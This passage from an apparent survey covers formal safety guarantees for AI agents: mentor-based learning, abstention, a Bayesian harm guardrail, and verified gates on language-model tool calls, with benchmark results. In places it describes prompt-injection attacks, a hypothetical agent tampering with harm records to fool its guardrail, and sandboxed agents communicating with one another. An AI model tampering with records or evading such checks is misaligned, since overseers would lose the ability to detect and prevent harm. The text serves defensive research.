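All these guarantees compare the agent with its mentor. If the mentor falls down the stairs one day in ten, an agent with no regret may do so too. Plaut and colleagues say in the 2024 paper that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, it may be better to avoid the application. The mentor doesn't have to be good at the task, but if the mentor packs slowly, an agent that packs just as slowly still meets the guarantee. Kosoy's agent can do better, because it learns which of the adviser's safe actions is best.

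The mentor could instead watch the agent and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues agree that this would be better if the mentor could recognise every danger, but they doubt that a person could do so in complex environments. A person may never take some fatal series of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar, without knowing that it is fatal. That person can still be a safe mentor when choosing the actions, but might not veto the fatal series if the agent proposed it.

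### Whether the agent can tell what is unfamiliar

Local generalization seems to fail whenever a small difference matters. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where the risk of cancer might jump at 3 mm. They answer that a better description would place 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots far apart, and that the agent needs only a way to measure how far a new situation is from earlier ones, not the description itself. But this measurement has to be perfect, and they concede that reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is a major open problem. If the robot has seen its mentor go through the left door, and the right door looks the same to its camera, it will go through the right door without asking.

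*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) found this weakness in practice. The paper tested agents on CoinRun, a video game in which agents often learn a goal that matches the intended one only during training. Asking for help consistently improved performance, but agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after making mistakes. Further tests suggested that this internal state did not represent the coin at all, so the agents could not have noticed when the coin was in an unusual place.

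This also matters for timing, because in the theorems the answer always arrives before the agent acts. It is useless for a robot to ask for help after it has started to skid. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for learning when to hand over control. The benchmark is harder than the theoretical setting in one respect, because the agent never interacts with the expert during training.

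Records of earlier accidents can show an agent which outcomes are permanent. Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, give the example of a path across thin ice that takes 10 time units if the ice holds. Half the time the agent falls through, which uses up the whole episode of 50, so the path takes 30 on average, while a detour takes 20. A model that predicts only the average outcome places the agent somewhere between the ice and the far bank, so it never predicts a fall.

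Their planner, CoLaP, samples several possible futures and estimates the travel time between situations separately in each direction. In the records, falling into the water takes one step and nobody ever gets out, so the estimated time to get out becomes very large. CoLaP had the highest average success rate on nine simulated tasks, but it has no safety guarantee. If the records contain no falls into a hazard, that hazard will be missing from its sampled futures, as it would be from a learned transition graph.

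### When nobody can be asked

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replace the mentor with the option of doing nothing. At each step the agent either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows a policy it learned earlier, for a reward of at most 1 with no lower limit. The policy does well on familiar inputs, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from them.

They prove that an agent that always acts on its first input, as standard algorithms do to try each option once, can have an infinite expected loss. But no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee that its average loss tends to zero if every input is at distance T from the familiar ones. Acting might then earn 1 each time or lose LT − 1 each time, and, as with the two doors, the agent can't find out which without acting.

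The algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar inputs, and stops acting wherever it has evidence that acting is harmful. If all inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, its average loss per step tends to zero, though the bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The method also requires that doing nothing always be safe, as it is for a robot in a hall but not for an aircraft in flight.

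Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tried a simple version with 12 language models that use software tools. They instructed the models to quit when they lacked confidence. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average safety score rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by 0.03. No theorem covers these models, which must themselves detect when a situation is unfamiliar.

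## Formal requirements on language-model agents, from 2024

A language-model agent consists of a language model that chooses actions and a surrounding program that carries them out, for example by sending an email, running code or cancelling a booking. Each request from the model to the program is a *tool call*. These agents usually come fully trained, and they deal with websites, software and people instead of a warehouse with four places. Some researchers want to bound the harm such agents could do in the world. Others only check each tool call against written rules.

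### A model of the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems should have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee. They consider testing insufficient because it can miss serious failures. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release.

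Their proposal has three parts. A *world model* describes how the AI system affects the world, a *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. A shield already has this form, with its abstraction as the world model and pruning as the verifier. But the proposal covers much more than a water tank. The world model must include every future effect that matters to the specification and should, if possible, allow for more than can really happen. Because people's behaviour is hard to predict, the model could list a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier would have to prove safety for each.

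Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, level 3 is a model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics. They also note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This bound falls towards zero as n grows, as does the bound for a shield that limits only the risk per step.

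*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single model with a list of theories, whose probabilities are updated as data arrives. Before each action, a guardrail computes the probability of harm under every theory that is still plausible. It blocks the action if the highest of these probabilities exceeds a limit.

A theory counts as plausible if it holds at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all more likely theories. Suppose four theories have probabilities of 70%, 25%, 4% and 1%, and α is 0.05. The first two are plausible, but the last two would need at least 4.95% and 5%. If the risk of deleting a folder is 0.1% under one plausible theory and 3% under the other, the guardrail uses 3%, whatever the two implausible theories predict.

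Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the initial probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays plausible. In that case the guardrail never underestimates the risk. The theorem doesn't require a transition graph or p_min, and the data may come from the agent's own changing behaviour. But the true theory must be on the list, and choosing α requires a lower bound on its initial probability.

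The guardrail was tested on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms, which explodes if a reward is too high. There were 1,024 equally likely reward patterns, so 95% confidence required α to be below about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the machine rarely exploded but the agent earned little. Explosions were frequent when α was close to 1. The limit applied to each action separately, and games lasted up to 25 actions, so at a limit of 10% the machine often exploded even when the guardrail used the true theory.

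Data cannot always show what counts as harm. One theory may predict when harm occurs, and another when somebody records it. Both fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate, but if the agent tampers with the records, the data favour the wrong theory. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small enough α keeps both theories plausible until the tampering starts, so the guardrail could block the first act of tampering if the true theory counts it as harm. They leave several problems open, including the amount of computation required and how to stop an agent from exploiting errors in a learned risk estimate.

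### Whether such a model is possible

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that formal proofs need fully specified rules, which physics, chemistry and biology are far from having. Even with such rules, it would be very hard to obtain models and starting data accurate enough for strong guarantees about the real world. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes a similar point about biology, where researchers don't yet know what much of our genetic material does.

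Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument seems weaker, because a plan can succeed without an accurate model of its side effects. An agent can free disk space by deleting old files without knowing whether anyone needs them, but a safety guarantee has to cover the harm to anyone who does.

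Proofs about software are easier to argue for. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a program that examined a neural network trained to add numbers and wrote Python code for the algorithm it found. The researchers then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example. *Formal Verification is Overrated* also supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

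Dalrymple also directed Safeguarded AI, a programme of ARIA, a British public research funder. The programme had planned to invest in specialised AI systems that would use its mathematical tools. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) announced that it would broaden the tools instead, because general-purpose models had improved faster than expected. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* describes a toolkit that fleets of AI agents can use to produce formally verified artifacts. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme now applies these tools to cybersecurity, and Dalrymple has become a technical adviser. Because programs follow exact rules, much of Dickson's objection doesn't apply to this work, but a proof about a program doesn't cover everything an agent might do with it.

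### Rules that a program or a model applies

Rules about tool calls require much less knowledge of the world. They are useful because, as *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out, many tools carry out any correctly formatted call. If a company's policy forbids cancelling a non-refundable booking but its booking tool allows it, the rule holds only as long as the model applies it. A gate, meaning a program between the model and its tools, can check every call and block forbidden ones.

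*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response, for example "before a bank transfer, if the recipient is not a family member, ask the user". The response can also stop the agent, make the model reconsider, or run a predefined action. The check looks at the proposed action and the current state, so most rules prohibit single steps.

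The checks are short programs. In a test with a household robot, one check allows pouring only onto objects on a list, so the robot may pour water on a houseplant but not on a laptop. The researchers wrote these checks from descriptions of the risks in the benchmark, and they prevented every hazard in the test. Checks that OpenAI's o1 model wrote from a few examples caught only 71% of the hazards.

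The rules also caught most of the risky code that an agent tried to run. They flagged 333 of 364 programs, leaving out two categories where the agent's code turned out not to contain the intended fault. A person then allowed 58 of the flagged programs because they were harmless. Of the 31 programs the rules missed, 22 were in one category, code that leaks information through side channels.

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses language models for much more of the process. GPT-4o extracts rules from policy documents and writes them in temporal logic, which can express requirements on whole sequences of actions. Other models then decide whether conditions such as "this message contains private data" are true, and a program checks the rules against their answers. Because some extracted rules may be wrong, each rule has a learned weight instead of being absolute.

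On recorded runs of web agents, ShieldAgent judged about 91% correctly, raised false alarms on 4.8% of safe runs and identified 90% of the broken rules. These rates are measured, and the system has no guarantee like that of a shield, despite its name. If a model fails to recognise private data, a formal check of the rules can't correct the error.

### Gates with a proof

*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) writes its rules in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. The rules can refer to the past, as in "cancel a flight only after looking up its details" or "modify an order at most once". Such a rule has to hold at every call and depends only on what has happened so far, so it is a safety requirement. The gate denies any call that no rule permits, and any call for which it lacks the necessary data.

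The gate provably allows a call only if the rules permit it, for every set of rules and every history. The proof covers the step from the facts to the gate's decision. It doesn't show that the rules capture the company's policy, that the program reading the database reports its contents correctly, or that every consequential call goes through the gate.

For most rules, the gate uses facts from the database and its own log, not the text that tools return, so an attacker can't fake a customer's approval by hiding a note in a web page. Recognising real approval is harder. In the customer-service tests, a separate language model simulated the confirmation screen from the conversation, and its mistakes could record consent that nobody had given.

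*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) also checks the agent's plan before it acts. Its rules can link calls to one another. For example, every cancellation must come after a call that checked the same reservation and found that none of its flights had been flown. The agent writes its plan as a flowchart with conditions, and Dafny, a program verifier, checks that the plan can't get stuck and that every path through it follows the rules. The agent may still deviate from its plan, and some plans fail verification, so a gate also checks each call as it happens.

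Soteria also covers some duties. In one benchmark, an agent that writes a file must later read it back to confirm the result. The verifier checks that every successful path through the plan includes this step, and the program checks for unfulfilled duties when the task ends. The end of the task thus becomes a deadline for a duty that otherwise only had to be met eventually.

The table compares agents with and without each system. Task success counts all completed tasks, including those in which the agent broke a rule.

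| System and test | Violations | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household robot | Hazards in up to 79% of tasks per category → 0% | 58.6% → 54.3% on safe tasks |
| ShieldAgent, six web environments | Rules broken in 32–77% of successful tasks → 20–49% | – |
| LeanGuard with feedback, customer service | At least 33 forbidden calls → 0 | 72.7% → 70.9% |
| LeanGuard with feedback, attacks on agents | 57.9% of direct attacks succeed → 5.9% | 53.1% → 12.5% on harmless tasks |
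| Soteria with Claude Opus 4.6, airline service | 11 violations → 0 | 64.0% → 88.0% |
| Soteria with Claude Opus 4.6, long computer tasks | 34 violations → 0 | 30.2% → 18.6% |

The zero violations reported for LeanGuard and Soteria are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers counted violations of the same rules that the gates enforce. *NOMOS* (2026) warns that a gate that only applies rules will apply defective ones exactly as written. He and colleagues found and corrected wrong and missing rules while auditing their results. In LeanGuard's customer-service test, a language model that judged the runs by the company's full written policy found violations in 6.5% of runs with the gate and feedback, compared with 9.7% without a gate. Some of these were the judge's mistakes, while others concerned requirements missing from the formal rules.

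LeanGuard's large loss in the attack test came from letting agents read data but not change it. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely require changing data, success stayed at 75% while direct attacks fell from 55% to 2%. In customer service, telling the agent which rule it had broken helped, whereas a gate that only refused calls reduced success to 68.9%.

He and colleagues conclude that agents need not trade utility for safety. This fits their customer-service results, where a verified plan helped the agent finish its task. On the long computer tasks, however, two of the four models completed fewer tasks with Soteria than without it. Claude Opus 4.6 still completed more tasks *without a violation* when using Soteria, 18.6% compared with 11.6%.

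They also tested AgentSpec, which kept 46.5% to 93% of runs free of violations, depending on the model and benchmark. AgentSpec applies its rules mechanically, so some of the remaining violations probably occurred because rules about single steps can't express every requirement on a sequence of calls.

More expressive rules can still be too broad. Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, checked recorded runs against temporal rules about calls, their contents and their timing. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) reports that the general-purpose rules in that study raised an alarm on 29.3% of harmless runs, which a gate enforcing those rules would have interrupted.

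Developers can also train an agent to follow temporal rules written as logical formulas. In *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026) add a training penalty for action sequences that are likely to break such a rule. The rule can require the agent to reach a goal as well as avoid hazards, and the method needs no model of the environment. In navigation tasks, the agents met their requirements more often and earned competitive rewards, but the method guarantees neither result.

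### Which premises hold

The theorems about shields and learning agents assume a known transition graph, correct labels for good and bad states, a fixed environment and a finite number of states. Each assumption holds for some language-model agents and rules.

A gate that only forbids certain calls needs hardly any of the transition graph. The water tank's shield had to look ahead because water keeps flowing whatever the agent does. A customer-service agent can always decline to make a call, so a gate can block forbidden calls one at a time without leaving the agent with only forbidden options. This seems to be the main reason proofs are possible for these agents.

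A rule about outcomes, such as "no customer's data may leak", requires the graph. Nobody has that graph for agents that browse the web or run code, because a single shell command can do almost anything a computer can do. LeanGuard therefore blocks tools whose effects it can't determine. Calls to these tools made up 13% of the calls it blocked during the simulated attacks.

Even a carefully designed environment can allow a transition that its designers left out of their model. According to Greenblatt (2026), who helped to write METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes in July 2026, and the agents communicated with one another. A formal model that treats each sandbox as a separate environment has no transition by which one agent can affect another. A proof based on that model could be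 correct and still not apply to these agents.

**Labels.** A program can recognise the name of a tool or the amount of a refund exactly. Deciding whether a command is destructive, a customer has agreed or a message causes harm often takes judgment. If a model recognises 90% of violations and its errors are independent, it has a 65% chance of missing at least one of ten violations. An attacker can raise that chance by looking for cases the model misses.

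**Fixed environment.** A gate's proof doesn't depend on the language model, so it still holds after the model is upgraded. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues consider this important for military staff work, where the models are bought from vendors who update them (*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, 2026). But tools and websites also change, and rules that rely on their old behaviour may then fail. Soteria stops the agent if a tool's result contradicts the tool's description, though only after the call has run. This is still safer than the 2017 shield, which permits everything after a contradiction.

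**Finite states.** If a language model's state is the text it has read, 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 10^470 states. A learning guarantee that requires more samples as the number of states grows is useless at this size. But a gate needs to track only the facts in its rules, and LeanGuard's three customer-service policies need only 45 rules for 43 tools.

As a result, the shielding theorem's safety guarantee carries over to these agents, but its optimality guarantee doesn't. Sankar et al. and He et al. measure how many tasks an agent completes, but neither group proves how close the agent comes to the constrained optimum.

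### Requirements that a gate can enforce

The results suggest writing rules for these agents as prohibitions on events that a program can recognise, and as duties with deadlines, though no theorem establishes how the rules should be written. The table gives examples.

| What the owner wants | A rule that a gate can check |
|---|---|
| Customers pay only what they agreed to pay | No charge without an unused confirmation of that exact amount |
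| The agent doesn't destroy other people's work | No deletion of a file that the agent didn't create during this task |
| The agent checks its work | After writing a file, read it back within five calls and before finishing |

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods, notes that a simple logic of past events can check whether an alarm goes off within k steps, but not whether the rate of false alarms stays below a limit, because that requires arithmetic. Rules about location can also be hard to check. A file may be in a folder on a server in a data centre, and any of these links can change while the agent works. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues show that first-order temporal formulas can't in general follow such a chain, so their framework checks location separately.

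When a deadline arrives, a gate can block every call except the required one, just as pruning left the warehouse robot only the option of leaving its desk. A language model might respond by doing nothing, so it's safer if the surrounding program can perform the duty itself, as AgentSpec's predefined actions allow. This works for duties such as reading a file back, but the program would have to call on a person for an honest account of what went wrong, which it can't write itself.

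An agent can also cause the same harm in ways that a precise prohibition doesn't cover. LeanGuard checks what an agent does with its tools but not what it tells the user. Attacks that did harm through the agent's reply still succeeded in 30.2% of LeanGuard's customer-service and travel runs, compared with 41.0% without a gate.
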